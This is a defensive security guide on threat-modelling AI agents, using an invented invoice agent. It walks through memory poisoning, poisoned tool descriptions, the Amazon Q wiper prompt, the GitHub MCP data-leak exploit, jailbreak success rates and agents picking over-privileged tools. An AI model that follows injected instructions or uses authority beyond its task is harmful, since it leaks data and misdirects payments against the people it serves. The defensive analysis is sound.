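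Google rated the likelihood and impact as low. The attack works only if the user continues the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves something. A false age is also fairly harmless. The rating would be less reasonable for the invoice agent, because its memory affects payments and nobody sees it save notes.

Cisco researchers later found that a malicious code package could plant instructions in the memory of an agent with more power, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. They called the vulnerability MemoryTrap. After the user copied a project, the agent noticed missing packages and offered to install them. Once the user agreed, the malicious text reached the agent's stored memory and global settings, so it affected other projects and survived restarts. Anthropic fixed this by removing stored memories from the system prompt, the part that holds the agent's most trusted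 instructions. In its post, OWASP calls this the right fix for the path Cisco found, but other agents may have the same weakness.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Suppose the invented company adds a currency converter from a public registry. The tool's description goes into every prompt. If that description included a sentence about how to handle payments, the model would receive it with every invoice, even if the agent never used the converter.

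Microsoft lists this kind of poisoning under MCP and plugin abuse, along with a related attack in which a malicious tool server overrides the behaviour of trusted servers. In the invoice system, the converter's description could change how the agent uses the payment tool. A scan for malicious code would miss this attack because it is written in plain language.

OWASP covers misleading tool descriptions mainly under protocol abuse (T16), and poisoned prompts and plugins under supply chain compromise (T17). A reviewer who skips T16 because the company doesn't use MCP should still read the descriptions of the company's tools.

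Microsoft recommends verifying where a tool comes from, scanning its description for hidden instructions, fixing the version and monitoring changes. Fixing the version guards against a supplier who publishes a harmless description, waits for companies to approve it and then changes it. This only works if the company keeps its own copy of the approved description. If the application downloads the description again each morning, the agent may read text the company never approved.

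#### Amazon Q

The best-known supply chain case involves the Amazon Q extension, which programmers install in their code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) cites a person who claimed responsibility and said they had submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July 2025, received administrator credentials and added a malicious prompt. Amazon included the prompt in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July.

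AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a GitHub access token with inappropriate permissions in the extension's build system. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the attacker added a function that started Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt telling it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. The function contained a syntax error, so it never ran. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

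The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that is not the number of people who received the malicious version. OWASP's guide describes thousands of affected developers, while AWS found that the code changed nothing in any customer's environment. Both accounts can be true, because developers did receive the malicious code, but a threat model shouldn't cite the case as an example of actual destruction.

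The Amazon Q incident is a good example of a supply chain attack but not of a poisoned tool description, because the attacker had to add code to start the agent. A review of code changes could have caught the attack, but checking the publisher would not have, because the release came from Amazon.

### How often hijacking succeeds

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, using some of the office tasks, and tested them on other office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A model that resists known attacks may therefore still be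 easy to hijack with new ones.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

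Those rates could be too high or too low for a real company. Participants saw the preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, information a real attacker usually lacks. But the rates were also lowered by beginners' attempts and early drafts, and by the requirement in most scenarios that the attack stay hidden from the user as well as do harm. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but a skilled attacker could well succeed more often than the average across all attempts.

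CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore have a better chance with attacks developed against a robust one.

Attacks succeed much less often on newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. TechFeed reports that attacks on it succeeded 0.2% of the time with one try and 2.0% within 15 tries, on a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the US and UK institutes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios with a browser agent. But CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% suggests that new attacks could succeed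 more often than the prepared attacks in a benchmark.

OpenAI published results for its GPT-5.6 models in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Indirect attacks had average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% across the three models. A reviewer who looked only at the direct rate would greatly underestimate the danger to an agent that reads strangers' emails. Anthropic's models were tested differently, so these figures do not show that OpenAI's are weaker.

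Attack success rates also depend on the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With the safeguards, they still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts.

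Gray Swan now repeats its competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week contest against agents in production. Such contests should give companies better evidence because they also test the software around the model.

### The arithmetic for the invoice agent

Suppose 1% of hostile emails succeed against the invoice agent, and each email's chance is independent of the others. The chance that all 100 emails fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

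1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A fraudster who sent one email each working day would send 100 in about five months. If 0.2% of such emails succeeded, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 18%, and if 3% succeeded, it would be 95%.

Repeated attempts are only approximately independent. The table compares measured results for repeated attempts with the results expected from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from another Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

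| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 (TechFeed) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

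The measured results are lower in every row. A likely reason is that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

A low average attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean a particular company is safe. Suppose five companies use similar agents. At one of them, 5% of hostile emails succeed, while the other four agents resist every attack. The average is 1%, but after 100 hostile emails the first company has a 99% chance of at least one successful attack. The invented company can't tell from a published average which group it belongs to, so it has to test its own agent with its own tools and instructions.

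It can also reduce the number of attempts. If invoices from unknown addresses go straight to the clerk, a fraudster first has to take over or convincingly imitate a known supplier's account, which is harder than sending 100 emails.

### Provenance, separate contexts and checks on memory

Because some attacks will probably succeed, the company should record where text came from, limit what that text can influence, and check what the agent saves.

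A provenance record lists the source of each piece of text. When the model generates new text from that source, the application has to include the original source in the new text's record. In the Gemini attack, Gemini wrote the summary itself, so a label reading "written by the model" would have hidden the document's influence.

In the invoice system, nearly everything would then carry an "outside" label, and a rule against acting on outside text would stop all work. The payment system could instead reject only account numbers that carry the label.

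Labels work best when ordinary software enforces them. Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating external text from trusted text could have blocked EchoLeak, but the labels they suggest work only if the model follows them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two Microsoft techniques that differ in this way. Spotlighting isolates untrusted text for the model, while FIDES aims to block indirect injection with fixed rules about where information may flow.

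The company could separate contexts more completely by using two model runs. One run would read the email and return only an invoice number, a supplier number, a date and an amount. The application would check that each had the right format and pass them to a second run, which would plan the next steps without seeing the email. The format check would reject an instruction hidden in the date field but not a false amount, so the application would also have to compare the amount with the purchase order.

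Starting a new session for each invoice would limit contamination from earlier steps. Microsoft similarly recommends limiting how much external content can influence a session. However, the agent would lose useful context from a long dispute with a supplier, so the clerk could handle those cases.

To protect its memory, the invoice agent could save notes only in fixed fields, such as how often a supplier bills and what language it writes in. There would be no field for bank details or for exceptions to the company's rules. Asking the clerk to confirm every note, as Embrace The Red recommends for Gemini, would add to the clerk's already heavy workload, so the company could require confirmation only for notes that affect payments.

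Each note should also record the email that led to it, and the company should keep earlier copies of the whole memory. OWASP's guide recommends keeping such copies to investigate and reverse an attack. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free OWASP tool that tracks where memory content came from and can restore the memory to an earlier state. The tool's benchmark contains only 40 hand-picked attacks, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that it would stop new ones.

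With these records, a company that discovered a false invoice in June could find every note that came from the fraudster's emails, restore the earlier versions and recheck the payments made since.

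## Checking for tool misuse and excessive agency

With good records, the company can restore its agent's notes, but it may never recover money the agent has paid out. How much harm a fooled agent can do depends on its tools and how freely it can use them.

### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition applies whether a hostile email or an ordinary misreading caused the bad output. OWASP names three root causes, and a system may have more than one.

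| Excess of | Meaning | OWASP's example | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | A tool can do things the task doesn't need | An agent that should only read documents has a tool that can also delete them | The tool for updating suppliers' phone numbers can also change their bank accounts |
| Permissions | The account behind a tool has more access than the task needs | A tool for reading a database logs in with an account that can also delete records | The payment key also allows refunds |
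| Autonomy | The agent takes high-impact actions without an independent check | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking | The agent can make any number of payments of up to €2,000 |

One of OWASP's examples combines excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. An assistant summarises a user's incoming email, but its email tool can also send messages. A hostile email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by using a tool that only reads email, logging in to the email service with read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

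These fixes are not equally strong. With a read-only login, the email service blocks all sending, even if a developer later installs a more powerful tool that uses the same login. The read-only tool protects the user only until someone adds another tool. OWASP warns that developers sometimes try out a tool, replace it and forget to remove the old one. The third fix depends on the user reading every message carefully.

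Whether a power is excessive depends on the agent's task, so the reviewer needs a specific written description of its job. "Deal with supplier invoices" would justify almost any power, while "Match each invoice to a purchase order and pay the account on file" gives no reason to let the agent change that account. The reviewer can also check the logs for functions the agent hasn't used for three months, though the company may need some of those once a year.

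### How tool misuse differs

OWASP's entry on tool misuse (T2) describes attackers who use deceptive prompts to make an agent abuse its tools without exceeding the agent's permissions. ASI02 is broader because it also covers an agent that misunderstands an honest request.

Excessive agency is a property of an agent's design, so it can exist for years without causing a loss. The invoice agent has it because its key allows refunds that the agent doesn't need to issue. Tool misuse is an event, such as the agent sending a refund to a fraudster. A threat model should therefore record the unnecessary refund permission as a vulnerability and the false refund as a threat.

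An agent with only the powers it needs can still misuse them. For example, an agent that has to pay invoices may pay a convincing fake. OWASP therefore says that its entry on excessive agency only partly covers tool misuse. It adds that agents increase the risk because they keep memories and can delegate work to other agents.

The two entries also call for different work. The team can remove an excessive power, but if the agent needs the power, the team has to check how the agent uses it, for example by having the application compare every payment with a purchase order.

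### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

Some misuse involves several tool calls, each of them harmless by itself. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gets a customer service agent to extract the records of high-value customers and then send them out by email. Two calls would be enough to do something similar with the invoice agent:

1. A fraudster writes as a supplier and asks for a list of "all open orders for our group", naming a competitor as part of the group. The agent looks up both companies' purchase orders. It may query any order because it has to match any invoice.
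2. The agent emails the list to the fraudster. It may write to any address because new suppliers write from addresses the company has never seen.

An agent might read a competitor's prices from a database and then email them outside the company. The database and the email service would each be correct to accept the agent's key. Preventing the leak requires a rule about the combination, since neither permission is wrong in itself.

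A reviewer can look for such chains by checking the tools in pairs. The invoice agent's five tools make 20 ordered pairs (5 × 4), few enough to check in an afternoon. Thirty tools would make 870, so a team with that many should pair only the tools that read confidential information with those that send something out, and the tools that change records with those that act on those records. In the invoice system, the most dangerous pair is editing a supplier's record and then making a payment.

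The list of ways data can leave the system should include the agent's ordinary replies. OWASP describes an agent that retrieves sensitive data through one tool and puts it in an answer the user can see, so the leak doesn't require an email tool.

To guard against the price leak, the application could let the agent send order details only to the address on file for the supplier named in the order. The agent would keep both tools, but a supplier's new accountant writing from a different address would get no details until a clerk updated the record.

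### Tools that run code

Checking tools in pairs is little help when one of them can run code, because that tool can do almost anything the server permits. OWASP lists this danger separately, as T11 in the guide and ASI05 in the top ten. In one of its scenarios, an attacker manipulates an agent that manages cloud servers into writing a configuration script with hidden commands, which extract passwords and keys and turn off logging.

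AutoGPT, OWASP's example for ASI05, is an open-source agent that could write and run Python programs. In 2023, researchers at the security company Positive Security had it summarise a web page they controlled, and text on the page led the agent to run their code. By default, AutoGPT asked its user to approve each command, but the researchers could make it display coloured messages that resembled its own and could trick the user into approving. In some installations, the code could also escape from the container meant to confine it once the user restarted AutoGPT. The developers later fixed both flaws.

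The attack started with the hostile page, but it became serious because the agent had a code tool. An agent that could only read and summarise would probably have produced nothing worse than a false summary. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the improper output handling entry in OWASP's new list for language models explicitly covers output that manipulates a terminal's display. One attack can therefore fall under three or four entries.

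OWASP advises developers to replace open-ended tools with narrow ones. An application that needs to save a file should have a tool that only writes files, because a tool that runs system commands could do far more. If an agent must run code, OWASP recommends using a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. It also recommends manual review of any code that needs elevated privileges.

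The invoice agent runs no code, but suppose a developer adds a Python tool to read suppliers' unusual spreadsheets. If the tool runs on the same server as the application, hostile code could find the payment key and use it to make payments without passing through the application's checks. The tool should therefore run in a sandbox that contains a copy of the spreadsheet but no keys, and has no network connection.

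### The 2026 ranking and its incident data

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's new Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026). Unbounded consumption, the runaway use of computing resources, climbed further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest move in the list.

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For this one, ReversingLabs reports, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, and 6,639 records, about 86%, had enough detail to sort. The project's leaders gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incident data one quarter, so that one unusual year could not override the vote. The data could still move an entry when it differed greatly from the vote.

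The specialists' vote and the public incident data were close on excessive agency. Invicti reports that both indicate damage is occurring in agents. This is better evidence than a vote alone because the danger appears in public records as well as in specialists' predictions. However, the specialists had probably read about many of the same incidents, so the vote and the data are not fully independent.

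The data can't show how often agents fail, because calculating a rate also requires knowing how many agents were in use and what powers they had. If companies deployed ten times as many agents in a year, incidents could rise even if each agent became safer. The records also cover all kinds of applications built on language models, so 6,639 is not a count of agent incidents.

Public vulnerability databases are also biased because they mostly record flaws in widely used products, including flaws that researchers found before criminals did. If the invented company gives its own agent a key with too much access, no product has a flaw, and the company has little reason to tell anyone. Public records may therefore miss many cases of excessive agency in systems that companies build for themselves.

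These counts also depend on how incidents are classified. When a hostile email makes an assistant forward someone's inbox, prompt injection is the trigger, and excessive agency is the weakness that lets it cause harm. Filing the case under excessive agency alone would raise that category's count and lower the count for prompt injection. This could partly explain why prompt injection appears so rarely in the data, alongside OWASP's explanation that teams defend against it well.

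For the invented company, the new ranking is a reason to review its agent's powers early, but it doesn't estimate the likely loss. Although the ranking has changed, Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) finds OWASP's advice on excessive agency much the same as in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, summarises similar advice from Steve Wilson, who co-led the project: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson also works for Exabeam, a security company. The advice is sound, though security vendors benefit when the problem appears urgent.

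### A spending cap and a removed power

The company can limit how much the invoice agent spends or remove some of the agent's powers. The two measures protect against different losses.

Without a daily cap, 40 false payments of €2,000 would cost €80,000. A cap of €10,000 a day on automatic payments would let only five through, reducing the possible loss by €70,000, or 87.5%. The reduction could be larger, because 40 is the agent's usual workload and a hijacked agent without a cap could make 60 payments. Like the approval limit, the cap belongs in the payment system. OWASP recommends that the system receiving a request check whether it is allowed, rather than rely on the model to decide.

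The cap resets every morning, so a fraud that nobody noticed for five working days could cost the company €50,000. Rate limits work in a similar way, and OWASP classes them as measures that reduce the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it. They also give people more time to notice a problem. An agent that reaches its daily cap by half past nine should set off an alarm.

An email announcing "new bank details" can lead an agent to redirect a supplier's payments. Removing the agent's right to edit supplier records prevents this, provided that the application copies each account number from the supplier's record.

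The cap applies only to automatic payments. Preventing the agent from editing supplier records also protects payments that a clerk approves. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's account number to a fraudster's in March, and a genuine invoice for €9,000 arrives in April. The clerk checks the amount and the purchase order, finds both correct and approves the payment, which goes to the fraudster.

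An agent that can't edit records could still pay a real supplier twice, or pay a false invoice from a dishonest one already on file. The cap limits those losses, so the company needs both measures.

### What the limits cost

Each limit makes the agent less useful. If automatic payments normally total €8,000 a day, with the 40 invoices averaging €200 each, a €10,000 cap would rarely delay a payment. On a day with €13,000 of genuine bills, though, the last €3,000 would have to wait for the clerk. Raising the cap to €15,000 would avoid most such delays but increase the possible daily loss by half.

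Removing the agent's right to edit records adds little work if suppliers seldom change their details. Four changes a week, at ten minutes each, would take the clerk 40 minutes. A company with thousands of small suppliers would have more work and might let the agent edit phone numbers and addresses but not bank accounts.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to this whole approach. In comments quoted by ReversingLabs, Maccherone argues that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it may make it both less capable and less secure. Maccherone adds that an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance, and therefore recommends that organisations invest in noticing failures quickly, finding their causes and letting the system adapt.

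The argument is strongest for agents that maintain software, where a fault may be easy to detect and a change easy to undo. It is weak for the invoice agent, which doesn't need access to suppliers' bank accounts to repair anything. Quick feedback may also come too late, since a fraudster can move the money on within hours. A limit also doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour, because a payment system can refuse the sixth payment of €2,000 whatever reasoning led to it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins, says permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not, which is similar to ReversingLabs' point.

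Still, Maccherone is right that controls can pile up. A team that adds an approval step after every incident may end up with an agent that saves no time.

### Human approval under volume

OWASP recommends limiting an agent's autonomy by requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Unlike a spending cap, this safeguard weakens as requests increase, because the reviewer has less time for each one. A clerk with 30 minutes a day for approvals can spend six minutes on each of five requests, enough to open the invoice and call the supplier. With 40 requests, the clerk has 45 seconds for each, and with 100, only 18 seconds.

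OWASP's entry on overwhelmed reviewers (T10) describes attackers who overload them on purpose with too many tasks, complicated decisions and false deadlines. Attackers may also tamper with the approval screen to hide important information. A busy system can cause the same overload without an attacker.

Misplaced trust (ASI09) can make human approval ineffective even when there are few requests. In an OWASP scenario for the related threat of human manipulation (T15), a hidden instruction makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The user trusts the assistant's answer and makes the transfer. Even a reviewer with plenty of time might make the same mistake if they saw only the assistant's answer.

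The approval screen should take the account number and amount directly from the payment order and show them beside the account used for the supplier's last payment. The agent's explanation can appear below, marked as the agent's own text.

The company can also limit how many requests the clerk receives. With a limit of 15 a day, the clerk can spend two minutes on each, and any others wait until the next morning or go to a second clerk. Some suppliers would be paid late, and an attacker could fill the queue to delay payments further. The company would therefore need to let the clerk move urgent invoices from known suppliers to the front.

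## Checking for confused deputies and identity abuse

When the invoice agent orders a payment, the payment system checks the agent's key but has no information about who wanted the payment. A fraudster without a key can therefore steal money by misleading the agent, which has one. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

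### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, and Tymshare gave it permission to write files there.

The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a valid licence. Tymshare lost the billing information.

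The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler refused to write customers' output anywhere in its own directory, it would also block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it blocked only writes to the billing file, someone would have to update the compiler for every other sensitive file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence.

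The licence belonged to the compiler and not to a particular request, so it applied to whatever the compiler wrote. Tymshare first let the compiler specify, for each file, whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the rules kept growing. The last version Hardy wrote down of the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

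Hardy's answer is the capability, a reference that both identifies something and gives permission to use it. A program can't create one just by knowing a file's name. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file wouldn't have a capability for that file, so they couldn't give one to the compiler.

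### From the compiler to an agent

The invoice agent can fail in the same way:

1. **User.** A clerk starts the agent, with instructions to process the mailbox.
2. **Hostile text.** The agent reads a fraudster's email that presents a false invoice as an urgent debt.
3. **Agent.** The model generates a payment order for €1,800.
4. **Token.** The application attaches the agent's key to the order. Many systems use a token here, a digital pass that software presents with each request.
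5. **Tool.** The payment system finds the key valid and pays.

The agent's key plays the same role as the compiler's licence. But Tymshare's customer used the compiler directly, while the fraudster is a third party whose text reaches an agent working for someone else.

This difference limits some of OWASP's advice. OWASP describes a confused deputy as an agent with higher privileges than its user, such as one that runs database queries the user couldn't run alone. It recommends checking that the person who submitted the prompt is allowed to take the requested action. That check would stop a junior employee from using an agent to read the payroll, but it wouldn't stop the fraudster, because the clerk who started the agent is allowed to pay invoices.

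### The GitHub MCP exploit

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the problem on GitHub. A user has a public code repository, on which anyone can report a bug, and several private ones. The user connects Claude Desktop, an application for Anthropic's models, to the account through GitHub's MCP server. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker files a bug report on the public repository that contains instructions for an agent.
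2. The user asks the agent to look at the public repository's open reports.
3. The agent reads the hostile report, follows it and fetches information from the private repositories.
4. The agent puts that information into a proposed code change on the public repository, where anyone can read it.

The agent revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so there was no real victim. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

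heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could access private information because the MCP server works through the user's account. The attack didn't exploit a bug in the server. The user had asked about one repository, but the agent had authority over all of them. Checking the user's permissions wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the user was allowed to read the private repositories and post in the public one.

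OWASP uses this case as its example of a supply chain vulnerability (ASI04), but that label fits poorly. Invariant Labs stresses that the attack works even when every tool is trustworthy. A team that followed OWASP's label might verify who published the MCP server and find nothing wrong. Goal hijacking (ASI01) and identity abuse (ASI03) are better labels, because hostile text redirected an agent that had more authority than its task needed.

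Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, and gives a sample rule allowing only one repository per session. That rule would have blocked the third step. It would also block legitimate work across two repositories, and a hostile report could still make the agent propose harmful code in the public one. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but a token limited to the public repository would also have prevented this leak.

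### Why a language model remains confusable

In a post on prompt injection for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can't fix it the way they can fix a classical confused deputy.

Hardy's compiler opened files at particular points in its code, and a programmer could specify at each point whose authority applied. But a model generates every tool call from one prompt that mixes the company's instructions with a fraudster's email. Telling the model to state whose authority it is using wouldn't solve this, because the email could lead it to name the clerk.

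Capabilities therefore protect an agent less than they would have protected the compiler, because they limit which resources the agent can access but not how the model combines them. Even if the invoice agent had separate capabilities for reading purchase orders and emailing suppliers, hostile text could still make it leak one supplier's prices to another.

David C recommends ordinary software safeguards around the model and cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After opening a supplier's email, the invoice agent could do only what the supplier may do, such as submit an invoice or ask about the supplier's own orders. The application would enforce this by withholding the payment key for the rest of the task. A clerk or ordinary software would make the payment.

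The rule is harder to apply when a prompt contains text from several people. If one supplier forwards a message from another, the cautious choice is to keep only the privileges both suppliers have, which may be almost none. The application must also determine who wrote each text, but fraudsters can forge a sender's address.

David C also advises companies to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. If an agent isn't allowed to make payments after reading an email, any attempt to do so is a clear warning. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

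### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can act as its user, on behalf of its user, or as itself. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging tokens, calls the first impersonation and the second delegation. The table applies all three to the invoice system.

| Arrangement | Name in the payment log | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | The clerk | Older software that accepts only employees' accounts |
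| Delegation | The clerk, with the agent acting | A task that a clerk has requested |
| The agent's own identity | The agent | Routine invoices that arrive overnight |

The company can limit the impersonation token to certain actions, a short period or a single use, so the agent doesn't have to get all of the clerk's rights. But within those limits, the payment system can't distinguish the agent from the clerk. If the clerk later denies making a payment, the log won't show which of them made it.

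If the agent has its own identity, it is easy to find in the log, but no employee's name appears beside its payments, so the company should make someone responsible for it. The agent's permissions also tend to grow, because one account has to cover every task it might do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity. The company can still log the agent under a persistent identity, as long as that identity carries few permissions by itself.

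### Token exchange and the record of who acted

Token exchange lets software trade one token for another with less authority. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to review a supplier's record, and the invoice agent asks the checking agent to verify the bank details:

1. The clerk logs in, and the invoice application receives a token that identifies the clerk and covers both payments and supplier records.
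2. The application sends this token to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. It adds a second token that identifies the invoice agent, and requests permission only to read supplier records.
3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy. It issues a new token that names the clerk as the person represented and the invoice agent as the actor.
4. The checking agent exchanges that token for one that covers only this supplier's bank details. The new token names the checking agent as the current actor and the invoice agent as an earlier one.

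If an attacker misleads the checking agent, the agent can't use its token to make a payment or open another supplier's record. But Jones and colleagues allow servers to limit tokens this way without requiring it, so a badly configured server could issue a token with the same permissions as the original.

How an application requests a token also matters. The token grants every requested permission at every named service. If the application asks for "read" and "write" at the mailbox and the supplier database, the agent can write to both, even if it only needed to write to the mailbox. Using a separate token for each service would avoid this.

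The chain of names helps an investigator trace a wrong change back to the clerk. It has less effect on access decisions, because the receiving service is allowed to base them only on the token's main contents and the current actor. If the company suspects the invoice agent, the authorisation server has to refuse the exchange, since the supplier database can't reject a token just because that agent appears earlier in the chain.

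Cancelling the clerk's original token doesn't necessarily cancel any tokens software has obtained with it. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and one example token in the standard lasts only 60 seconds.

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards provide components for recording delegation, but no consistent way to do so across different kinds of token or to classify the actors. The proposal would add both to OAuth, the family of standards that includes token exchange. It is an individual's draft, and the April version expired on 1 November 2026. NIST has a separate project on agent identity. For now, a company that passes tokens to another organisation's agents should test whether the other side interprets the delegation record correctly.

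### Inherited, cached and stolen credentials

OWASP's guide separates privilege compromise (T3) from identity spoofing (T9), while the top ten combines them in ASI03.

Inherited credentials give an agent authority that its developers intended for something else. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a programming assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private repository public. In the invented company, the checking agent could similarly inherit the payment key if a developer created it by copying the invoice agent's settings.

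Cached credentials outlast the task that needed them. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists agents that store credentials which later sessions misuse. Suppose an error message from the payment system contains the key, and the invoice agent saves the message in its notes. A month later, an email asks for "the technical details of the failed payment", and the agent sends them. The application should attach the key outside the prompt, so the model never receives it. A reviewer can search the prompts, notes and logs for anything that looks like a key.

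Permissions can also persist without a stored key. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T3, an attacker persuades an agent to turn on temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting, then exploits a configuration error to keep them. The rights should expire automatically, even if the agent doesn't give them up.

An attacker who steals an agent's credential doesn't need to mislead the agent. OWASP describes an attacker who finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to impersonate the agent across a company's services. The attacker keeps access until someone cancels or replaces the token.

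The invented company's payment system should itself check that each account number matches the supplier's record, just as it enforces the approval limit and the daily cap. If the application copies account numbers from supplier records but the payment system accepts any account, a thief with the key can pay anyone up to €2,000 at a time.

Under T9, OWASP also includes a confused deputy scenario in which hidden instructions make an agent send malicious emails in its user's name. Replacing the agent's credentials would not stop this attack, because nobody stole them. A threat model should therefore list credential theft separately from attacks that trick an agent into misusing its own credentials.

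### How common excess authority is

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that classed 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows as over-privileged. These figures cover ordinary software, so they show that companies habitually granted more permissions than needed before they adopted agents.

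In the paper's tests, which covered 544 scenarios, six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that models do this more often after a temporary failure, based on a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. For example, if a read-only lookup timed out, the invoice agent might try the tool that can also edit supplier records. A mistake could then do more damage, even without an attacker.

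Two studies examined MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 servers and found insecure authorisation in 2,846 (46.4%). Some servers did not check callers at all, while others checked the first caller and reused that approval for later callers. If the invoice system's server reused approvals this way, a clerk could approve a payment tool in the morning and another program that could reach the server could use it all afternoon.

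An attacker first has to reach the server, so that percentage doesn't mean outsiders could break into nearly half of all installations. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular open-source projects related to MCP and found that eight, about 9%, had problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The samples differ, but the smaller figure better indicates how often the weakness is severe.

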